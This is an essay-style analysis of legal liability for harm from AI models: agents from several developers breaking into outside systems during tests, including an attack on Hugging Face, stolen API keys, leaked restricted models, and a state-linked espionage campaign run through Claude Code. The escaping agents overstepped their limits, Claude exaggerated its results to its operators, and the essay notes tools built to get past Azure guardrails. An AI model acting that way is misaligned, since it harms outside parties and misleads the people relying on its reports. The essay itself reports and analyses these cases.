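| High degree of risk | Models from four companies entered outside systems during tests | Most test runs end without an escape |
| Harm likely to be great | An agent could reach a hospital or a power company | The known losses are mostly repair costs and exposed data |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Developers admit that their safeguards are imperfect | Better isolation might have prevented the known escapes |
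| Activity is uncommon | Few companies have such models | More companies will have them soon |
| Unsuitable place | The test network had a route to the internet | A properly isolated network is the right place for such a test |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | A repeated test may teach little | Tests show what a model can do before the public gets it |

The third factor could decide many cases. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable. The court reasoned that ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough.

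On that reasoning, a claimant like Hugging Face would have to argue that a serious risk remained even with reasonable care to win under strict liability, whereas to prove negligence it would argue that OpenAI could have stopped the agents with a modest precaution. A claimant may plead both, but good evidence for one will usually weaken the other.

The *Restatement (Third)*, from 2010, has a shorter test. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". Weil, the Houston law professor, argues that training and deploying frontier models plainly meet the second condition because they need enormous computing resources. He thinks the dispute is about how much risk remains after reasonable care. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous abilities will spread to more developers, which will make the activity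 harder to call uncommon.

A California case helps Weil's argument. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), poison gas from a fumigation job spread through a building and made a man seriously ill. The state's Supreme Court held the exterminator strictly liable. Fumigators used the gas routinely, but the court treated its use as uncommon because there were few fumigators. By the same reasoning, a test that every leading lab runs could still count as uncommon.

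Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. Ramakrishnan treats this as a serious difficulty for claims about released models. It matters much less for an internal test, because the developer is the user.

### How much testing to do

The main economic argument for strict liability is that it gives people a reason to limit how much of a dangerous activity they carry out. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for accidents that happen anyway, so it can ignore the remaining risk. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too, so it has to consider whether the next test is worth running as well as how carefully to run it.

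Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call the choice negligent. If the driver had to pay for every accident he caused, he would take the long route only when the view was worth the added risk.

In an invented example, a developer runs a hacking test in rounds and takes every precaution the Hand formula requires. Each round still carries a 0.5 percent chance of an escape that would do $2 million of damage to strangers, so the expected harm per round is 0.005 × $2,000,000 = $10,000. The developer learns less from each round than from the one before. The gains in the table are what it earns after paying for the round and its precautions.

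| Round | Developer's gain | Expected harm to strangers | Run under negligence? | Run under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | $30,000 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | $15,000 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | $6,000 | $10,000 | Yes | No |
| 5 | $1,000 | $10,000 | Yes | No |

The precautions are the same under both rules. But the last two rounds earn the developer $7,000 and cost strangers an expected $20,000, and only strict liability gives the developer a reason to skip those rounds.

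According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that negligence depends on missing precautions, so it doesn't cover harm from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a court can find that going ahead with the activity at all was careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

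He is right that courts can find a whole activity negligent, but negligence is much less suited to judging how much of an activity is reasonable. A jury could decide that nobody should have run a test with an open route to the internet, but it is very unlikely to find that the fourth round was reasonable and the fifth negligent.

### Benefits the developer cannot capture

The example assumes that only the developer gains from the tests. Suppose instead that the developer publishes the software flaws its model finds, and that this saves other companies $8,000 a round. The fourth round now produces $14,000 of benefits for $10,000 of expected harm, so it is worth running. Under strict liability, the developer still wouldn't run it, because it would pay for all the harm and receive only $6,000 of the benefit.

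The fifth round produces $9,000 of benefits and is still not worthwhile. Negligence therefore leads to one round too many, at a net cost of $1,000, while strict liability leads to one too few, at a net cost of $4,000. With these figures, negligence does better once outsiders gain more than $6,500 per round.

This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability. He thinks the objection is especially strong for general-purpose models, because they can help so many people who never pay the developer. Weil would respond by keeping strict liability and subsidising the benefits. In the example, a grant of $8,000 a round would lead the developer to run exactly four rounds.

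Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could administer such a scheme. A general subsidy would not stop a developer from making its model refuse a useful request that might lead to a lawsuit, so the payments would have to reward particular abilities in particular circumstances. This is a good objection for a chatbot that answers millions of unpredictable questions, but a weaker one for safety tests, because a public agency could specify the test it wanted and pay for it.

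### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

A company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs it nothing more. Ramakrishnan argues that this weakens strict liability more than negligence. Under negligence, a careful company might escape liability, which gives it a reason to take precautions even against harm it could never pay for.

He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent chance of disaster. An advanced programme costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5 percent chance, while a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1 percent chance. The comprehensive programme is best for society because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one but prevents an additional $800 million of expected damage.

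The developer's choice can be calculated from Ramakrishnan's figures, though he does not do so himself. The table adds the cost of each programme to the damages the developer should expect to pay, which can never exceed the developer's $5 billion.

| Safety programme | Strict liability | Negligence, if the court requires the advanced programme | Negligence, if the court requires the comprehensive programme |
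|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic programme because it is cheapest. Negligence improves on this if the court requires the advanced programme. If the court requires the comprehensive one, the developer does better by remaining careless and risking bankruptcy. So Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can give better incentives here, but neither rule gets this developer to the level of safety society needs.

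Insolvency would not have mattered for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI could easily afford to rebuild another company's servers. It is therefore a poor reason to doubt strict liability for ordinary break-ins, though it is a reason to doubt it for catastrophes.

### Misuse by customers

Ramakrishnan thinks a general rule of strict liability would give absurd results when people misuse a model. His example is a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. The developer helped to cause the theft, so under a general strict rule it would have to pay. He expects almost every court to reject that result. But he also calls it indefensible to make developers immune from liability for misuse.

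A narrower rule might impose liability without fault only for abnormally dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan objects that the line would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid on its own would presumably qualify, but it's less clear whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would too. He thinks a court could separate these cases only by comparing risks and benefits, as courts already do in negligence cases.

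These objections concern models that other people use. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose the task and ran the model itself, and no customer misused it. A legislature could make developers strictly liable for break-ins during their own tests without making them pay for every crime a customer commits. Ramakrishnan's points about insolvency and about benefits that developers don't capture would still apply to such a rule, but his point about misuse mostly would not.

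### Proving that the developer was careless

Strict liability would also spare victims from proving what went wrong inside a developer's systems. Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor, told Axios that courts can sometimes spare them this without a new rule. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that without examining the car's data.

Ramakrishnan proposes a similar inference in negligence law. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. He would also extend the duty of care to some purely financial losses when a model behaves like a serious human wrongdoer. An agent's break-in at another company would be an obvious candidate for both changes, but no court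 is bound to adopt these proposals.

Under his version, unlike under strict liability, a developer might still win if it could show that it had isolated the test properly, watched it continuously and stopped it at the first warning. The victim would then bear the loss. The basic disagreement between supporters of the two rules is whether that is fair.

Liability, with or without fault, can also discourage a developer from looking for risks. Test results that reveal a risk may later help a victim prove causation, and may support punitive damages if the developer ignored them. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make this worse, because a developer would gain less from showing that it had investigated carefully. He therefore wants regulators to oversee testing before any harm occurs, whatever the liability rule.

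*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes two other options. A legislature could give developers immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure, which would reduce the incentive to hide risks. Or it could create a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault. Immunity alone would leave a company like Hugging Face worse off than negligence law does, so a legislature would probably need to combine the two.

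### Whether courts will go this far

Ryan Calo expects American courts to stay with negligence if they see AI as socially useful. He told Axios that negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, had already argued the opposite in July. Developers themselves say that their models are getting better at hacking and that the guardrails will never be perfect. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) concludes from this that advanced AI resembles blasting, where some debris may land in the wrong place however careful the crew is. Strict liability would also spare juries from interpreting cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires. Under his version, both the company hosting a model and the person using it could be liable for the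 full loss.

Porcaro concedes that courts might not impose liability without fault, because they have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, and most cyberattacks cause financial loss or expose data. He thinks judges might extend the rule, especially if an attack leads to physical harm. State legislatures could also adopt it themselves.

Even if Calo's prediction is correct, it may not be a good argument for the result. Dynamite is useful too, and blasters still pay for the damage it does. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, warns that judges who treat strict liability as a policy tool can classify the activities they favor as ordinary. The more lenient negligence rule then subsidizes those activities, and the injured pay for the subsidy. Developers would have to show that their tests benefit the public enough to justify that subsidy.

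### Product liability and Congress

American law also has a form of strict liability for defective products, but courts have not settled whether it covers software. Many have treated standalone software as a service rather than a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed.

Even a favorable answer would not help Hugging Face much. Product liability covers things that a company sells or distributes, and Ramakrishnan points out that a model used only inside the company that built it is neither sold nor distributed. He cites the Hugging Face attack as a real example of harm from internal use. The same gap exists when someone steals a model's weights before release. Negligence can cover both situations because it does not require a sale. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities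 does not require one either, so the gap is a reason to doubt product liability in particular.

Two federal proposals would add to these rules. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under principles borrowed from product liability. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, and the FTC would enforce that duty. The duty might not cover a company that an agent attacks, because the company is usually not a user of the model. Axios described the Take It Down Act, which concerns intimate images, as the main AI-specific federal law enacted so far. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

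### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers only products that go on the market or into service after that date, so it does not apply to the July attack.

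An injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety when judging defectiveness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Among other defenses, the manufacturer can in most cases escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defense.

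The directive rejects part of the unauthorised-access view. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage. If a hacker exploits a defect in a home robot and the robot injures someone, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation, though it may try to recover a share from the hacker. The victim still has to show that the weakness was a defect, since even a reasonably secure product can be hacked.

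Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, which do not include purely financial ones. It would not cover a loss like the one Haykel describes, in which OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission in 2025. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, which are liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money.

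| Loss caused by a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A company has to rebuild its servers | No, because the victim is a company |
| A patient is injured when an agent disrupts a medical device | Yes |
| A family loses photographs it had not backed up, and pays to recover them | Yes |
| A freelance designer loses files for a client | No, because the data was for professional use |
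| An agent copies somebody's private messages | No, because a leak does not destroy or corrupt data |
| An agent spends its user's money without permission | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The "Yes" entries assume that the agent is a product the directive covers, which is doubtful for an unreleased research model because its developer has not placed it on the market. A claimant could argue that the developer had "put it into service" by using it internally, since that phrase covers products that are first used before any sale. But the directive's examples are lifts, machinery and medical devices, and the first use must take place in the EU as part of a commercial activity. A research test on American servers would probably not qualify. If an attack like the one in July happened next year, the directive would be of little use to Hugging Face, because it is a company and because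 an unreleased model did most of the damage.

National law may not be ready everywhere. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), the Austrian government consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. A directive does not normally bind private companies until a country passes a law to implement it, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the old rules for a while. National judges must still interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

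In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in a wider range of AI cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Recent incidents have revived the debate, including the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses that question with the Italian MEP Brando Benifei and others.

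The European Parliament split over the issue in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law that would make companies liable for harm they cause while building and testing AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI has reportedly suggested something similar for developers of models that can launch cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Act lets regulators fine developers, but those fines do not compensate victims.

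## When an outsider gets hold of the model or its compute

If a thief uses a small company's password to run an AI model, the company can receive a huge bill. Making developers strictly liable for their own tests would not help the company, because the harm comes from a person deliberately using a model they have no right to use, not from an escaped agent. The unauthorised-access view was made for this situation. But victims can rarely find the thief, so somebody else has to bear the loss, and cloud contracts usually assign it to the customer.

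### LLMjacking

"LLMjacking" is security researchers' term for using stolen keys or cloud accounts to run large language models (LLMs) at the owner's expense. The key is often an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the account to bill, so anyone who has it can run up charges on that account.

In May 2024, *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) reported that researchers at the security company Sysdig had caught an intruder trying to reach ten AI services with stolen cloud credentials. Brucato calculated that a victim who didn't notice such an attack could lose more than $46,000 a day. Sysdig believed the attackers meant to sell the access to other criminals while the account's owner paid for it. By July 2024 the number of requests had risen tenfold, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*.

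The resale of stolen access is now well established. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes an underground marketplace that sells it over Telegram and Discord. Pillar Security, which investigated the same operation, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its own decoy AI servers between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, according to Techzine. Because decoys have no paying owner, this figure measures how often criminals attack but not how much they steal.

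Better evidence on losses comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant had handled cases in finance, retail, technology and transport. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the report's finding that fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked access. These losses are probably not typical, because companies with small losses don't hire Mandiant.

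*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a reseller that charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited access to advanced models and left the victim with almost $1 million in costs. The reseller would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in as much as the victim lost, so the thief's profit is a poor measure of the harm. In another case, criminals made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second on average.

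Several of the victims in Mandiant's cases had never switched on the AI services that the criminals used, so they had no AI budget to monitor and no reason to expect an AI bill. Their losses came entirely from a permission they didn't know their accounts could use.

Resellers can get cheap access to a model at the expense of a customer or the provider. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* covers research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found resellers offering Anthropic's Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. They did this partly by using stolen credentials, and partly by quietly substituting other models and harvesting users' data. A separate investigation by Matt Lenhard, summarised by Willison (2026), found that resellers also abuse free trials and sometimes pay with stolen cards. A stolen key costs the customer who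 owns it, at least at first, while an abused free trial costs the provider.

### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Microsoft has sued the thieves themselves. It filed the case against ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 and named four of them two months later. Candid.Technology's *Microsoft starts naming miscreants in its AI service abuse lawsuits* lists them as Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but did not name them. It calls the wider network Storm-2139.

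Tech Monitor reports that the group allegedly collected credentials that customers had publicly exposed and used them to access Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use of Its Generative*, the named defendants allegedly developed tools to get around the service's guardrails. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* says the purpose was to make sexual and misogynistic images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented.

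Microsoft sued under the CFAA and under copyright, trademark and racketeering laws, and added claims for trespass to chattels and interference with its contracts. If the allegations are true, the state of mind that was hard to establish at OpenAI is easy to establish here, because the defendants must have intended to build a tool for using other people's keys.

The case produced its main result early, when the court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft reported that some members then began blaming one another. A seizure can stop a scheme, but it does not repay the customers whose keys the group used or help the women in the images. Even if Microsoft wins damages, collecting them from individuals in four countries will be slow and may be impossible. The people held responsible under the unauthorised-access view are the right defendants in this case, but the victims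 may still get nothing from them.

### Outsiders who reached restricted models

Outsiders sometimes gain access to a model that its developer has decided not to sell to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to about 40 companies so that they could fix their own software first. A handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to it on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report described in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor.

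According to The Next Web, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is strong evidence that the access was real. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence that the access went any further. The group reportedly had not used the model for attacks.

The contractor presumably had some access for work, and using it to let friends in would be misuse. The friends had no permission from anyone, so they were breaking in. Better passwords would have done little to prevent the contractor's misuse. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access.

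Earlier leaks also started with people who had authorized access. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

Lindner also said that if a random online forum could reach Mythos, China already had. That does not follow, but the American government had similar worries. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, estimated about a 20 percent chance that a China-linked entity had obtained meaningful access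 to Mythos before the order. It thought SK Telecom, a South Korean company in Anthropic's programme, had almost certainly had access, but found it very doubtful that the company counted as China-linked.

The order shows how suspected access by outsiders can end up harming people who did nothing wrong. More than 100 security experts asked the government to withdraw it. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), they argued that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that defenders needed them. Anthropic also thought the measures went further than the security concern justified.

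### What the cloud contracts say

Cloud companies call their arrangement with customers "shared responsibility". The provider protects the buildings, machines and underlying software, while the customer protects what it puts on them, including its passwords and keys, and decides who may use them.

This arrangement divides the work, but the contracts determine who pays when a thief gets in. The table summarises the standard terms of the three largest cloud companies, though big customers can negotiate their own.

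| Provider | Use under the customer's credentials | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | The customer is responsible for all activity under its account, authorised or not | Except where Amazon's own breach of the agreement caused it |
| Google Cloud | The customer is responsible for its passwords and for "any use of its Account" | The customer must also try to prevent unauthorised use, and report it promptly |
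| Microsoft | The customer must keep its credentials confidential | The customer must promptly report possible misuse |

Amazon's wording is the clearest. Its exception gives customers an argument under the contract if they can show that Amazon failed to do something it had promised, but not if they simply lost a key.

There is a reasonable case for these terms. Only the customer knows where it has stored its keys and which of its programs need them. If the provider covered every loss, some customers would be careless, and a dishonest one could run up a bill and claim its keys had been stolen.

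But the law does not always put such losses on the customer. In the United States, a person whose credit card is stolen owes at most $50 for unauthorised charges, so card companies have a strong reason to detect fraud. That limit does not apply to API keys. The cloud company can see the spending as it happens, but its terms allow it to bill the customer even for spending it failed to question.

### The $82,314 bill

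Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that someone stole an API key from a team of three developers in Mexico on 11 or 12 February 2026 and used it to run Google's Gemini models on a large scale. In 48 hours the charges reached $82,314.44, far more than the team could pay. The team normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services, so this was about 38 years of its usual spending.

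The developers deleted the key, turned on stronger login checks and asked Google for relief from the bill. A Google representative cited the shared responsibility model and told them that securing credentials was their job, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). By early March, Google had not offered to adjust the bill. Tom's Hardware reported that the bill would bankrupt the company if Google enforced it.

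The size of the loss depends heavily on whether there is a spending cap. The thief spent $82,314 in 48 hours, an average of about $1,715 an hour. The table assumes that this rate was constant, and that the team would have chosen a cap of $500 a month and had spent none of it yet.

| Protection | When the spending stops | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | After 48 hours | $82,314 |
| A limit that rises automatically to $100,000 | After 48 hours, because the bill never reaches the limit | $82,314 |
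| An alert that someone acts on after 10 hours | After 10 hours | $17,149 |
| A $500 cap that takes 10 minutes to work | After about 27 minutes | $786 |
| A $500 cap that works immediately | After about 17 minutes | $500 |

The second and third rows come from customers' complaints. Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* (2026) describes users whose limits rose automatically to as much as $100,000, even though they had set budgets. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, the owner of a small family tire shop in Brazil wrote that the billing data for a $14,000 theft took ten hours to appear.

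A cap can also shut down an honest customer's product on its busiest day. If the chance of such a theft is 1 percent a year, a $500 cap that works immediately saves the Mexican team an expected 0.01 × $81,814, or about $818 a year. A team that spends $180 a month would probably accept the occasional interruption to save that much. A company that legitimately spends $1 million a month would need a cap so high that a thief could still do a great deal of damage.

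The Mexican team could not have set a monthly dollar limit, because Google first offered Gemini developers that option on 16 March 2026, a month after the theft (PPC Land, 2026). Google might reply that customers could already restrict each key's uses, and that a restricted key would have been worth much less to a thief. Both sides have a fair point, so it is hard to accept that either should bear the whole bill.

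Google's position is weaker when an existing key's permissions changed. The tire shop's owner says that turning on Google's AI Studio expanded what an existing key could do without clear consent. Other victims had previously run up only small charges, often for Google Maps. In *Unexpected $67k+ Gemini API spike in 19 hours*, a South Korean start-up reported a charge of more than $67,000 in 19 hours on a project that had never used Gemini in production. The key dated from 2016, and Google refused a refund at the first stage.

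These are the victims' accounts, and Google may dispute the details. If they are right, a customer could have left a key in public view when it could do little more than display a map, and the provider later let the same key be used to run up tens of thousands of dollars in charges. The customer would then have been only slightly careless. The provider would look much like the developer in the developer-responsibility view because it set the new permission, even though a criminal ran up the bill.

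Publicity has so far helped some victims more than their contracts have. In *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, Johnson (2026) interviewed two Google customers, Isuru Fonseka and Rod Danan, about their bills. Google reimbursed both after the article came out, but kept its policy of raising spending limits automatically. Vigliarolo (2026) reports in *Surprise AI bills leave AWS and Google Cloud users aghast* that Amazon's customers have also had surprise AI bills.

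### When a crime relieves the careless party

Misuse of a stolen key can also harm people who have no contract with anyone involved. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Sugue that stolen AI access could contribute to "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". A hospital harmed by such an attack might sue the customer whose key was stolen, or the provider whose controls failed to stop the thief.

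Either defendant would probably argue that the thief's act was a superseding cause, meaning a later event so independent of the defendant's carelessness that the law stops holding the defendant responsible for what follows.

Courts sometimes accept the argument. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a railway's tank car derailed and spilled petrol, and a man's match set the vapour alight. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if the man had lit the match carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire. Railways take precautions against derailment to prevent accidents, not to stop arsonists.

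The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the summary that supplied the test for abnormally dangerous activities, has a different rule for cases where a safeguard, such as a lock, is meant to prevent the crime. If the defendant's conduct was careless partly because somebody might commit the crime, the crime does not relieve the defendant of liability. Otherwise, a night watchman who slept through a burglary could always blame the burglar. The ruling against the hotel company Wyndham followed similar reasoning.

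In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a woman left her car on a San Francisco street with the key in the ignition. A thief took it and hit a motorcyclist. The California Supreme Court held that she owed the motorcyclist no duty, because an owner does not ordinarily have to protect strangers from a thief's bad driving.

The next year the same court decided *Richardson v. Ham*, in which a construction company had left a bulldozer unlocked overnight on a hill. Some young men started it but could not stop it, and it ran downhill and through a house. This time the court found a duty, because a bulldozer attracts curious people and can do enormous damage if they cannot control it.

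A lost key to an ordinary chatbot seems closer to the car, because millions of people can use the same model lawfully and a thief gains little beyond free service. Access to a model like Mythos seems closer to the bulldozer, at least if it can do what Anthropic says. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what an outsider might do with it, so a court would find it hard to call an outsider's attack unexpected.

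The comparison does not settle every case, because a developer could still argue that it had only failed to stop a thief. OpenAI lacks that defence for its own agents. The hospital would also have to prove that this particular key made a difference. That is difficult if stolen access costs $60 a month, since a thief who lost one key could have bought another the same afternoon. It should be easier with a restricted model, which has few substitutes.

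The provider can usually claim the bill under the contract without proving that the customer was careless, because the customer agreed to pay for use of the account.

### The EU's duty to protect the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, even if no theft has occurred. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, mentions model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised access among the dangers.

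The word "adequate" is vague. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Act itself gives malicious misuse relatively little attention, while the voluntary Code of Practice requires extensive security measures. A signatory must set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker its measures should stop, including non-state outsiders and insiders. The Code also counts a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems as an insider threat. A developer would need many of the same controls against that model as against a dishonest employee, whichever view of responsibility one prefers.

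Model weights justify stricter protection than access keys because a provider can cancel a stolen key in a minute but cannot recall stolen weights. Whoever has a copy can remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved. The Code therefore keeps the security commitment in force until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also exempts a model that is less capable than one that anyone can already download, because guarding it would achieve little.

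The duty probably would not help the Mexican developers, because the thief used their key to gain access through the normal route and took neither the model nor the machines. It is more likely to apply in a case like the Mythos one, though that could depend on whether a developer is responsible for its contractors' security. Moving a dangerous model to a vendor with weaker protection would hardly serve the rule's purpose.

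Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaches these obligations up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines do not go to victims. California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and penalizes them if they do not follow what they published. Neither law requires every theft of weights to be reported.

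### Customers who break the terms

Some people misuse a model through their own accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it confidently linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them.

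Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few points in each attack. The operators had told Claude that they were a legitimate security firm testing defences. Claude's output exaggerated its results and sometimes included credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check it. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent ten days tracing it, banned the accounts and warned the victims. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic's report contained too little technical detail to verify.

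The case does not fit either view well. The spies had working accounts, so they didn't need to break into Anthropic. But Anthropic does not allow customers in China or companies under majority Chinese ownership, and it would not have knowingly accepted them. Their use of Claude is best recorded as misuse of access obtained by deception, and their attacks on the thirty targets as attempted or successful break-ins. The spies intended those break-ins, so criminal law clearly applies, and the only difficulty is catching them.

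A victim might instead sue the provider for helping the outsider. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that social media companies had aided the group by letting it use their platforms. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, because the companies had offered the same service to everybody and failing to remove some bad users was not the same as knowingly taking part in a particular attack. That reasoning would give a good defence to a provider that bans spies when it finds them.

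A negligence claim would depend more on what the provider already knew about the risk. In August 2025, before it detected the spies, Anthropic had published an account of a criminal who used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations, so it knew that customers could use the agent for hacking. It had also built safeguards against this, and a court would have to decide whether they were reasonable at the time. A provider that found such a campaign and kept the account open for the revenue would have a much weaker defence.

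### Identity checks and monitoring

One response is to require companies that sell AI and compute to check who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. A year later, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had suggested limiting such checks to customers who buy very large amounts of compute.

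A high threshold keeps the cost down, but it would have missed the espionage campaign, because those operators used a finished model through ordinary accounts instead of training one. Catching them would require checks on people who use powerful models as well as those who rent thousands of processors.

Developers have begun to do this on their own. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked some business customers for government identification before giving them access to its most advanced models. Anthropic blocks Chinese internet addresses, requires a matching overseas payment card and bans companies under majority Chinese ownership, according to devtake, a technology news site. The site also reports Anthropic's disclosure in February 2026 that Chinese AI firms had still sent Claude 16 million queries to try to copy its behaviour. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of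 fewer than 700 queries each, which would not make a typical account stand out.

Identity checks don't stop LLMjacking, because a stolen key belongs to a customer who has already passed them. Providers can deal with it largely by monitoring usage and spending. When an account that spends $180 a month starts spending $1,715 an hour, or turns on an AI service for the first time and uses it all night, the provider can pause the account and check with the owner, without reading any prompts. This will occasionally interrupt an honest customer, but it could save tens of thousands of dollars.

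Catching a customer like the spies is much more intrusive, because their requests resembled ordinary security work and only the content could reveal them. Most alarms would also be false. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 are malicious, and its monitoring flags 90 percent of the malicious ones and 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 90 malicious customers and 9,999 innocent ones. If each account takes half an hour to review, staff would spend about 5,000 hours reading customers' private work, and more than 99 percent of those customers would be innocent.

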